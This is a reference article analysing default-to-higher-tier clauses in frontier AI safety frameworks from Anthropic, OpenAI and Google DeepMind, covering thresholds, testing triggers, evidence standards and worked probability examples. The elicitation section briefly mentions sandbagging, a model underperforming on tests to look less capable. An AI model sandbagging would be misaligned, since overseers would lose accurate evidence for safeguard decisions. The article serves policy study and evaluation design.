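# Default-to-higher-tier clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks

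## Capability thresholds and the clauses that apply when tests do not settle the matter

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy that links levels of dangerous capability in its models to the safeguards those models need. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The frameworks address extreme dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, or AI systems that speed up AI research beyond what people can oversee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

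Developers test their models for such capabilities before release, but the results are often inconclusive. Some frameworks address this with a default-to-higher-tier clause, under which a model counts as past a threshold unless evidence shows that it is below it, and the developer must then apply stronger safeguards. It is hard to say how much this apparently strict clause constrains developers, since the company that wrote it also runs and interprets the tests and can rewrite the policy.

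METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and that nine of the frameworks had capability thresholds. Companies made these commitments voluntarily, and Anthropic (2026) still called its policy voluntary when it announced version 3.0. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but developers still choose the thresholds.

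### Thresholds and tiers

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The set of safeguards attached to a threshold is a tier. The developer promises to apply a tier's safeguards if a model reaches the corresponding threshold.

One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model that reached it had to move from AI Safety Level 2 to AI Safety Level 3. Level 2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers, while Level 3 security had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run elsewhere) against organised criminals, terrorist groups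 and corporate spies. Level 3 also required the public product to withstand persistent attempts to extract dangerous help. Anthropic expected the security requirements alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk. A model that reaches High must have safeguards in place before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical must have them in place during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

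If-then commitments can define the thresholds more fully than the safeguards they trigger. Anthropic named thresholds that called for Level 4 before it had written down what Level 4 would contain. OpenAI had not specified its Critical safeguards either, and committed to halting further development until it had. If a default moves a model up to an undefined tier, the developer can only halt, improvise measures, or do nothing.

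### Why results are so often unclear

Testing can produce strong evidence that the model has the capability, strong evidence that it lacks it, or evidence that supports neither conclusion. The third outcome is common even when the testers do their work well.

Tests can be inconclusive partly because developers define thresholds in words but measure models with scores. Anthropic's weapons threshold depends on whether a model would "significantly" help a novice, and OpenAI's High threshold on whether the help is "meaningful" compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers cannot run the decisive experiment of watching novices try to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory procedure or tasks like ordering materials over the internet. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measures of "proxies". Someone must then judge what a proxy score implies about a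 novice in a real laboratory, and experts can disagree.

A failed test is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may have an ability that the testers did not bring out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy updates page that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. OpenAI also lists sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, as a research concern.

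A finding that a model is below a threshold has to hold until the next round of tests, while outsiders build better tools around the model. In its first policy, Anthropic promised a safety margin equal to a sixfold scale-up. It later admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, because the available methods could not give confident predictions. From version 2.0 of the policy, it asked for informal forecasts instead.

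As models improve, simple tests become less useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic accepted failure on software tasks of two to eight hours as enough to show that a model could not replace a junior AI researcher. Once models pass these tasks, that evidence is no longer available. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its automated-research threshold, which it defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the same statement it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments more subjective than it would like. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company "cannot rule out"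 Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### Ruling in and ruling out

A developer rules a capability in when it concludes from positive evidence that a model has reached the threshold, and rules it out when it concludes from evidence that the model has not. If the developer can do neither, the default determines which tier applies.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its model 100 troubleshooting problems to test whether it could guide a novice through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The developer's biologists agree beforehand that a model scoring under 30 could not guide a novice and that one scoring over 80 probably could. The model scores 55. It diagnoses the common faults but misses many of the subtle ones, and the biologists disagree about whether a novice could get past those alone.

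When tests do not settle whether a model has a capability, the same evidence can lead to different safeguards, depending on where the developer's rule places the burden of proof. If the developer raises safeguards only after confirming the capability, the model is released with ordinary safeguards. If the developer must rule the capability out to keep ordinary safeguards, the model is released with stronger ones or held back until they exist.

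The argument for requiring developers to show that a model is below the threshold is that wrongly omitting safeguards can do more harm than applying them unnecessarily. Let *p* be the probability that the model is past the threshold, *H* the expected harm that the stronger safeguards would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of applying them. The safeguards are worth applying when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If *H* is twenty times *C*, the break-even probability is 5 per cent, and few biologists would be 95 per cent confident from a score of 55 that the model is below the threshold. A developer who waits for proof that the model is past the threshold acts as if the break-even probability were far higher.

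The weakness of this argument is that nobody has trustworthy figures to put into it. *H* is much smaller than the full harm of a catastrophe, because most people who had dangerous help would never use it. *C* includes staff, delay and legitimate researchers' questions that the filters block. Anthropic named proportionality as a guiding principle of version 2.2 for this sort of reason. It wanted the heaviest protections on the riskiest models, without needlessly hindering the rest.

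Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic came to argue that its older policy had rewarded the company for not declaring a threshold reached, since the declaration would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A default toward the higher tier probably shifts this incentive, rewarding the company for finding that it has ruled the capability out. In the invented case, a developer that set its "clearly harmless" mark at 60 instead of 30 would keep the model in the lower tier under either rule.

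### The five elements of a clause

The direction of the default, then, is only part of what makes a clause strict or lax. Five elements do most of the work.

The *trigger* is the event that makes the clause apply. A clause that applies only after full testing does not cover a model that the developer chose not to test. Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. It judged this mainly by effective compute (training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress) and by the months of improvement in elicitation since that assessment.

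The *standard of evidence* is how strong the case must be that a model falls below a threshold before it may stay at its current tier. In version 2 of its framework, Anthropic called this case the required showing. It included "strong evidence" that the model lacked the relevant skills, but Anthropic did not quantify "strong". The clause applies often when the standard is demanding, but can go unused for years when it is loose.

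The *decision-maker* is whoever declares whether the evidence is sufficient. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, this was the chief executive together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. In both cases, the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to release the model.

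The *consequence* is what the developer must do once the default applies, and by when. Anthropic had to bring in the Level 3 safeguards and check that the model did not need Level 4. If the safeguards were not ready, the two officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. The deadline matters as much as the required action, because a clause that lets the developer release first and upgrade later adds no protection until the upgrade.

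The last issue is how a model returns to the lower tier. A default that applies because evidence is missing should end when that evidence arrives. In its sections on capability decisions and deployment, Anthropic explained how a model entered the higher tier but gave no separate procedure for bringing it back. Its assessments covered existing models as well as new ones, so later tests could in principle supply the missing evidence. Without a way to return a model to the lower tier, a developer has one more reason never to place it in the higher one. But if returning it is too easy, the company can quietly undo a decision it announced in public.

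### Written defaults, precautionary designations and early warnings

A precautionary designation is a developer's decision to apply the higher tier without finding that the model has crossed the threshold. It can follow from a written default. In version 2 of its framework, for example, Anthropic promised to act as though a model had passed the threshold if the company could not make the required showing. A developer can also make a precautionary designation without such a rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework, in its part on threshold decisions, lists three possible next steps for the company's advisory group: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The list is open-ended and contains no instruction for a model whose status is still unclear after the research, so OpenAI would be using its own judgement if it gave such a model the High safeguards.

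On the day of release, an outsider can't tell a designation made under a written default from one made without it. The difference matters when the company classifies its next model. If the policy contains a written default, the company breaks it by leaving that model in the lower tier on equally unclear evidence, and staff or critics can point to the sentence it broke. Without a written default, the company can make the same decision without breaking such a rule.

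Google DeepMind sets early-warning "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually involve safeguards, but it may include moving the alert threshold if the company finds that the model is still distant from the level and the risk is acceptable. Reaching an alert threshold therefore starts a review but does not by itself mean that the higher tier applies.

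### The main versions

All three companies have rewritten their frameworks, so the date of a decision determines which wording governed it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has nine entries:

- 19 September 2023, version 1.0: the first policy, built on AI Safety Levels.
- 15 October 2024, version 2.0: capability thresholds, and an affirmative case that a model is far enough below them in place of prespecified tests.
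- 31 March 2025, version 2.1: a second weapons threshold, and a split of the automated-research threshold into two levels.
- 14 May 2025, version 2.2: a narrower list of insiders against whom Level 3 security must protect.
- 24 February 2026, version 3.0: a complete rewrite, with regular Risk Reports and no fixed tiers for future models.
- 2 April 2026, version 3.1: a clearer threshold for automated research.
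- 29 April 2026, version 3.2: power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports.
- 26 May 2026, version 3.3: a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- 8 July 2026, version 3.4: a further revision of the automated-research threshold.

OpenAI has published two versions of its framework and a companion document:

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).
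- 15 April 2025, version 2: High and Critical as the only two levels, without the earlier "low" and "medium".
- 28 May 2026: a separate Frontier Governance Framework on legal duties in California and the European Union, which OpenAI (2026) presented alongside the Preparedness Framework and not as its replacement.

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, a page on the company's website, gives four dates:

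- 17 May 2024, version 1.0, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, announced.
- 4 February 2025, version 2.0.
- 22 September 2025, version 3.0: sharper definitions of the Critical Capability Levels and a fuller account of risk assessment, as Google DeepMind (2025) described it.
- 17 April 2026, version 3.1: Tracked Capability Levels, a new and lower set of thresholds in some areas of risk.

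## Which models must be tested, and how untested models are treated

A default-to-higher-tier clause can apply only if the developer decides to assess the model. Otherwise, the model usually keeps the previous model's tier, which in most cases has been the lower one.

The glossary in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy defines the Level 2 safeguards as the "current default standard for all Anthropic models", and Level 3 as the standard for a model that "cannot be certified" as suitable for Level 2. Anthropic can refuse to certify a model only after a full assessment, so a model that skips the assessment stays at Level 2. METR lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements that early frameworks shared, but the three companies set quite different rules for these.

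### Anthropic's "notably more capable" test

Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran a preliminary assessment of each new model, and of existing models where needed, to see whether it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed in full. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model had at least four times the effective compute of the earlier model.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no way to measure them directly.

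The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, in the policy's words, "no further testing is necessary". In a full assessment, Anthropic had to make the required showing and aimed to finish within about a month.

Anthropic measured increases in effective compute by model performance. If a new model does as well on a set of coding and science tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, the increase is fourfold. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to replace its method.

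Suppose Anthropic fully assessed Model A in January and kept it at Level 2. In May, it finishes Model B, which has three times the effective compute of Model A. The increase in compute is below the fourfold threshold and less than six months have passed, so Model B needs no full assessment and Anthropic releases it with Level 2 safeguards. If Anthropic had assessed Model B and the results had been unclear, the default would have moved it to Level 3.

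Anthropic applied the two conditions separately, although both kinds of improvement make a model more capable. In a footnote to version 2.2, it informally estimated that improvements after the main phase of training had multiplied effective compute by a further three each year. At that rate, four months of improvements multiply effective compute by about 1.4, which brings Model B's combined gain to about 4.3 times. A model just short of both limits would have gained nearly sevenfold. These figures are rough, since the footnote covers 2018 to 2024 and Anthropic wrote it to define a different threshold, but they suggest how much capability could build up between full assessments.

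Exempting Model B from a full assessment is arguably reasonable. To keep Model A at Level 2, Anthropic had to argue that it was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques, and to forecast how its test results might change before the next round. The case for exempting Model B relies on the margin this established for Model A. Anthropic also always compares a new model with the last one it *fully* assessed, so small increases in effective compute add up. If Model C has 1.4 times the effective compute of Model B, it has 4.2 times that of Model A, and Anthropic must assess it.

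The weakness is that the usual allowance for further training, a fourfold increase, was the same however close a model was to a threshold. If a model was just below one, the Responsible Scaling Officer could set a lower limit until the Level 3 measures were ready, but did not have to.

An average over many tasks can also hide a jump in one dangerous field. For example, a hypothetical model might gain eightfold on biology tasks but only 1.5-fold on coding and on general science. If the three count equally, their geometric mean is about 2.6, well short of the fourfold threshold. The officer could still order an assessment, provided someone noticed the biology result.

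### The three-month interval of 2023

Anthropic's first policy, version 1.0, would have required testing Model B. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Model B's tests would have been overdue, because the last round was four months earlier.

Anthropic's first policy also set a sixfold safety margin, deliberately larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue while the tests ran. On the rough estimate above, three months of better elicitation add a factor of about 1.3, so a model could gain at most a factor of about 5.3 between tests, which is within the margin. The later six-month rule allows a factor of nearly seven, which is above the old margin, but Anthropic had dropped the fixed margin by then.

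Anthropic wrote in the changelog for version 2.0 that it lengthened the interval because the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. For example, according to its policy updates page, the company finished its most recent evaluations three days late and used the delay to improve elicitation. This reason is serious because a hurried test is more likely to miss an ability, and the miss then counts as evidence for the lower tier. But the longer interval also leaves more models without tests of their own, and Anthropic published no estimate of which effect is larger.

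Neither number is still in force. Anthropic's version 3.4, of July 2026, mentions the fourfold and six-month conditions only in its changelog. The company now promises a Risk Report, a published assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It attaches no number to "significantly", so an outsider could not apply this rule by calculation, as was possible in Model B's case.

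### OpenAI's "plausible chance"

OpenAI's 2023 beta framework also had a numerical trigger, under which the company planned to run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 instead applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, if an existing Safeguards Report does not already address the associated risks. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal account of how its protections deal with a given danger.

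A deployment can therefore fall outside the framework for two reasons. If an earlier Safeguards Report covers the danger, the model should already have the stronger protections, so skipping new tests adds little risk. If OpenAI sees no plausible chance that the model will reach the threshold, it releases the model with ordinary protections and no capability tests under the framework.

Read literally, "plausible chance" is a low bar. It is better designed than Anthropic's conditions in one respect, because it depends on how close the model is to the threshold, which Anthropic's conditions ignored. If Model B's predecessor had come close to High, a threefold gain would surely give Model B a plausible chance of reaching it. But OpenAI has to estimate a model's abilities to decide whether to measure them, and outsiders have no figure to check that estimate against.

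OpenAI gives four examples of what the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the frontier, including significant ones used only inside the company;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing its weights;
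- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

In ambiguous cases the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model.

A footnote to the last example narrows it considerably. The footnote covers models that OpenAI makes from an earlier model by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), fine-tuning, or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). If OpenAI found the earlier model to be below High, the new one will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

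This makes sense for quantisation and most distillation, which tend to reduce a model's abilities. It is harder to justify for fine-tuning. OpenAI writes in the introduction to the same document that advances in reasoning can "unlock new capabilities without as much training" as before, and much of that progress comes from further training of an existing base model. A test result would be the best evidence that capability had jumped, but the footnote removes the usual occasion for testing. OpenAI can answer that its automated evaluations take few enough resources to run on nearly every model. It says it wants methods that keep pace with frequent releases, but version 2 requires those evaluations only for covered models.

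### Google DeepMind's intervals

Google DeepMind initially set numerical intervals for testing but later moved away from them. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the original wording from May 2024. The company was "aiming" to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Early-warning tests were meant to provide a margin for the gap between rounds of evaluation. Model B would also have been due for testing under this rule, because of the three-month interval rather than its compute.

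This schedule probably did not operate for long. Google DeepMind (2024) hoped to have the first framework fully in place by early 2025, and version 2.0 replaced it in February 2025. The summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) describes the company evaluating how close its models are to Critical Capability Levels but gives no testing interval.

In version 3.0, DeepMind promises to assess risk at "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model", as quoted in the online summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. A later version of that model needs another assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to the summary, the company also runs early-warning tests frequently and lowers the alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

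Version 3.1 added an earlier trigger. A model that reaches one of the new Tracked Capability Levels gets a proportionate assessment before it comes near a Critical Capability Level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version. This helps only with models the company is already measuring, and the company still decides whether an update is "material".

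### Two disputed releases in spring 2025

A lot can depend on whether a developer calls a model "frontier". On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card, the document in which it normally publishes safety results. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI published version 2 of its safety framework, which gives "every frontier model" it plans to release as the first example of what the framework covers. The section on testing scope does not define "frontier".

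When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This is the same kind of reasoning that let Model B through, and it is fairly strong here because OpenAI had tested the more capable o3 and placed it below High. It is still weaker than a test of GPT-4.1 itself, since a model can trail another overall and lead it in one field. The lack of a system card does not prove that OpenAI skipped the biological and cybersecurity tests on GPT-4.1, because in version 2 it promises to publish results only for "major deployments". Outsiders could not tell whether it had run those tests or relied on the results for other models.

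Google's dispute was over whether a release labelled "experimental" needed a model card, the company's equivalent of a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under that label on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish the card until mid-April. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google had held back the card because the release was experimental. She said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish documentation when the model became generally available. After the card was published, critics complained that it gave little detail and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework.

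If Doshi's account is right, Google tested the model before release and published the results late, which is a lesser fault than releasing an untested model. But during those weeks the public was already using the model, and outsiders had only Google's word that it had been tested. The wording of version 3.0 would make it harder to use the "experimental" label as a reason to skip testing, because an experimental release to the public is still an external deployment, but it does not settle when the results must be published.

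### Models used inside the company, and checkpoints during training

A testing requirement triggered only by public release misses models that a company keeps for its own use, which can be its most capable. An internal model can still be stolen, and it can do harm through the research or computer systems it works on.

Anthropic's version 2.2 covered this case fairly well on paper, because the conditions for keeping a model at Level 2 applied to storing it as well as deploying it. Version 3.4 is narrower. Its Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports, either from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully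 autonomous research. Chemical and biological weapons risks count when Anthropic decides whether a public release needs a separate analysis, but not when it decides whether a Risk Report must cover an internal model.

Anthropic must publish an analysis of such an internal model within 30 days of determining that it poses the greater risk, so a late determination delays the deadline. However, the company's next Risk Report must review any decision to deploy a covered model internally between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the coverage of unreleased models and on a review process before internal deployment.

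OpenAI covers significant internal agents if they substantially advance the frontier. During development, it tests a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecast is too low, the checkpoint would go untested. Google DeepMind promises to assess a model at its first external deployment, which does not by itself cover a model that never leaves the company. However, the online summary of version 3.0 of its framework describes early-warning tests after the main phase of training and after later stages.

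A model tested partway through training can seem weaker than it will become, because it has not yet had all its fine-tuning. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to fine-tune models for these mid-training tests and relied on the sixfold margin to cover the remaining error.

In one situation, version 2.2 did place an untested model in the higher tier. If Anthropic had a model that required Level 3 security and could not yet provide that security, the company would not train another model of "comparable or greater" capability. The limit was the restricted model's effective compute. Training of a new model had to stop at that point until the security was in place, even if the new model had not been tested for dangerous capabilities. Comparison with an earlier model led to more caution here because the earlier model was already in the higher tier.

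Anthropic later adopted a restriction that does not depend on an earlier model's tier. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced it on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on future models. The restriction covers no other use, and it ends after 14 days whether or not the model's assessment is complete.

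## What it takes to rule a capability out

Under a default-to-higher-tier clause, a developer that wants to keep a model in the lower tier needs evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. A model's failure on a test is such evidence only if the developer can show that the failure is unlikely to be due to bad prompting, a task that poorly represents the real danger, or the model not trying.

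### The four parts of the required showing

To rule out a capability under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to account for what outsiders could do to a finished model with "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It therefore had to consider how outsiders might modify the model, including a stolen copy, in the months after testing.

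The case began with threat model mapping. Anthropic had to describe who might misuse the model, by what route, to cause what harm, and which difficult steps the model would have to help with. It also had to make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat model carrying substantial risk. A gap in the mapping can invalidate the rest of the case. For example, a developer that tests only for help with laboratory work can miss the danger of a model that would mainly help someone obtain the materials.

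The evaluations then had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to explain the results and check at the time that they reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test. A broken software tool or a grader that rejects correct answers can make a capable model fail a task, and that failure looks like evidence of safety.

For the elicitation part, researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal the model or jailbreak it (use prompts to get past its refusals), so it tested versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. At minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. It also had to consider what an attacker could gain from expert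 prompting, further fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps).

The last part was forecasting how much widely available elicitation would improve before the next round of tests and how the model would then score on the same tasks. Anthropic regarded both as open research questions. Forecasts can also count against the lower tier. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

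All four parts of the showing had to hold at once, so a model could fail it without coming close to a threshold. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic warned of a possibly "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. It reported being in this position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### Ruling out by a lower checkpoint

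Testing directly for a distant capability takes a lot of resources, so developers look for an easier task that any model with the capability could do. A model that fails the easier task can't do the harder one either. Anthropic used two-to-eight-hour software tasks this way, and treated a model that could not do a wide range of them on its own as below both thresholds for automated AI research.

A model that fails these tasks cannot fully automate a junior researcher's job, because the job contains many such tasks. Passing them doesn't show that a model can do the job, which also involves choosing problems and recovering from weeks of wrong turns. Anthropic therefore treated a pass as a signal to start testing for the full threshold, report on its progress, and aim to have Level 3 security in place or nearly so. Models have since passed the checkpoint.

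METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, gives two conditions for a good checkpoint. The task must be a prerequisite for the dangerous capability, so an AI that cannot do it very likely lacks that capability. It must also be "robustly" beyond the model, even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with the full weights and code might make.

Anthropic's checkpoint meets the prerequisite condition better for its lower threshold than for its higher one. A model that cannot finish a four-hour task cannot replace an employee. It is less clear that such a model could not cause a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which was the higher threshold. Thousands of copies working on half-hour tasks under human direction might speed up research substantially, and a test of longer autonomous tasks would not detect this.

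METR's template also lets a developer argue by comparison with a model it has already tested and reported on. Anthropic did this in part in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed, and found Opus 5's research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. Comparison saves a lot of testing, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the assessment of the later model.

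### Inability arguments

Engineers in other industries have a longer tradition of writing safety cases, documents that explain why a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For AI, the simplest kind is the inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

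A worked example comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, who set out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down until each piece is specific enough to test:

1. The developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
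2. It chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. Here these are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.
3. It sets a pass mark by measuring people. If a non-expert with the model performs no better than a non-expert without it, and stays below a cybersecurity apprentice, the model has not lifted the attacker to a higher level.
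4. It runs the tests in several ways, for example with the model acting alone and with a person working alongside it, and shows that it elicited the model's abilities properly.

The exercise is valuable because it exposes assumptions that developers otherwise leave unstated. Under the template, developers consider at least the "easiest" risk models, those needing the least sophisticated abilities. The reasoning is that a model unable to help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere, which assumes that dangerous abilities arrive roughly in order of difficulty. The argument also covers only attacks that resemble known ones. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, and they concede that harm could outpace the monitoring.

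The paper lists other ways the argument could fail. Governments may keep attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. Commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on. A hostile state may have private data that would make fine-tuning far more effective than anything the evaluators tried. The template also assumes, without evidence, that the developer has identified every important source of under-elicitation.

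Goemans and colleagues also suggest attaching a probability to each claim and carrying it through the argument. Confidence in the whole argument can then be well below confidence in each claim. For example, if a developer were 95 per cent sure of each of four independent claims, it should be only about 81 per cent sure that all four hold (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). If one of the claims were false, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer give a reason to think so.

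### How much a clean result is worth

The figures in this subsection are invented. Suppose that testers give a model 20 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate per attempt is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 14 per cent. After 60 failures in a row the bound is about 5 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299.

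A 5 per cent success rate may still be dangerous, because an attacker who can recognise a success and keep trying has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers are as skilled as the attacker. A developer learns little more from sixty attempts with the same poor prompt than from a handful.

The bound covers one task, but the policy decision is about the whole capability. To make that decision, the developer needs a rough idea of how likely the model was to be past the threshold before the test, and how often the test errs. If 100 of 1,000 models are past the threshold, the prior probability is 10 per cent. A test that catches 80 per cent of those models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others gives a clean result to 20 models that are past the threshold and 810 that are not. A model with a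 clean result therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being past the threshold, or about 2.4 per cent. A stronger test that catches 95 per cent, with the same rate of false alarms, gives a clean result to only 5 models past the threshold, which lowers the probability to about 0.6 per cent.

Whether either figure is low enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. Say that unneeded safeguards cost 2 units and a missed dangerous model costs 100. By the break-even rule from the beginning of this reference, the default should then hold whenever the probability is above about 2 per cent. The weaker test does not bring the model below that line, and the stronger one does. Adding up the costs over the 1,000 models gives the same answer:

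| Policy | Missed dangerous models | Harmless models with unneeded safeguards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tier for every model | 0 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Lower tier after a clean weaker test | 20 | 90 | 2,180 |
| Lower tier after a clean stronger test | 5 | 90 | 680 |

Relying on the weaker test is worse than not testing at all and giving every model the higher tier.

The result is sensitive to the starting probability. At 8 per cent instead of 10, the weaker test would be just good enough. At 30 per cent, even the stronger test would leave about a 2.3 per cent chance that the model has the capability, and the default should hold. Nobody has a track record for setting the starting probability, and a company that prefers the lower tier could reach it by being slightly more optimistic at the start. Repeating a test does not reliably help. Two clean results from the weaker test would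 leave about a 0.5 per cent chance if their errors were unrelated, but a second test that misses the same things adds almost nothing.

### A real unclear result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of the weapons threshold. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the staff who judged the samples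 did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few people finished in either group that this is only weak evidence that the models did not help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

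Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. More of the AI group than of the other group reached the intermediate stage at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others.

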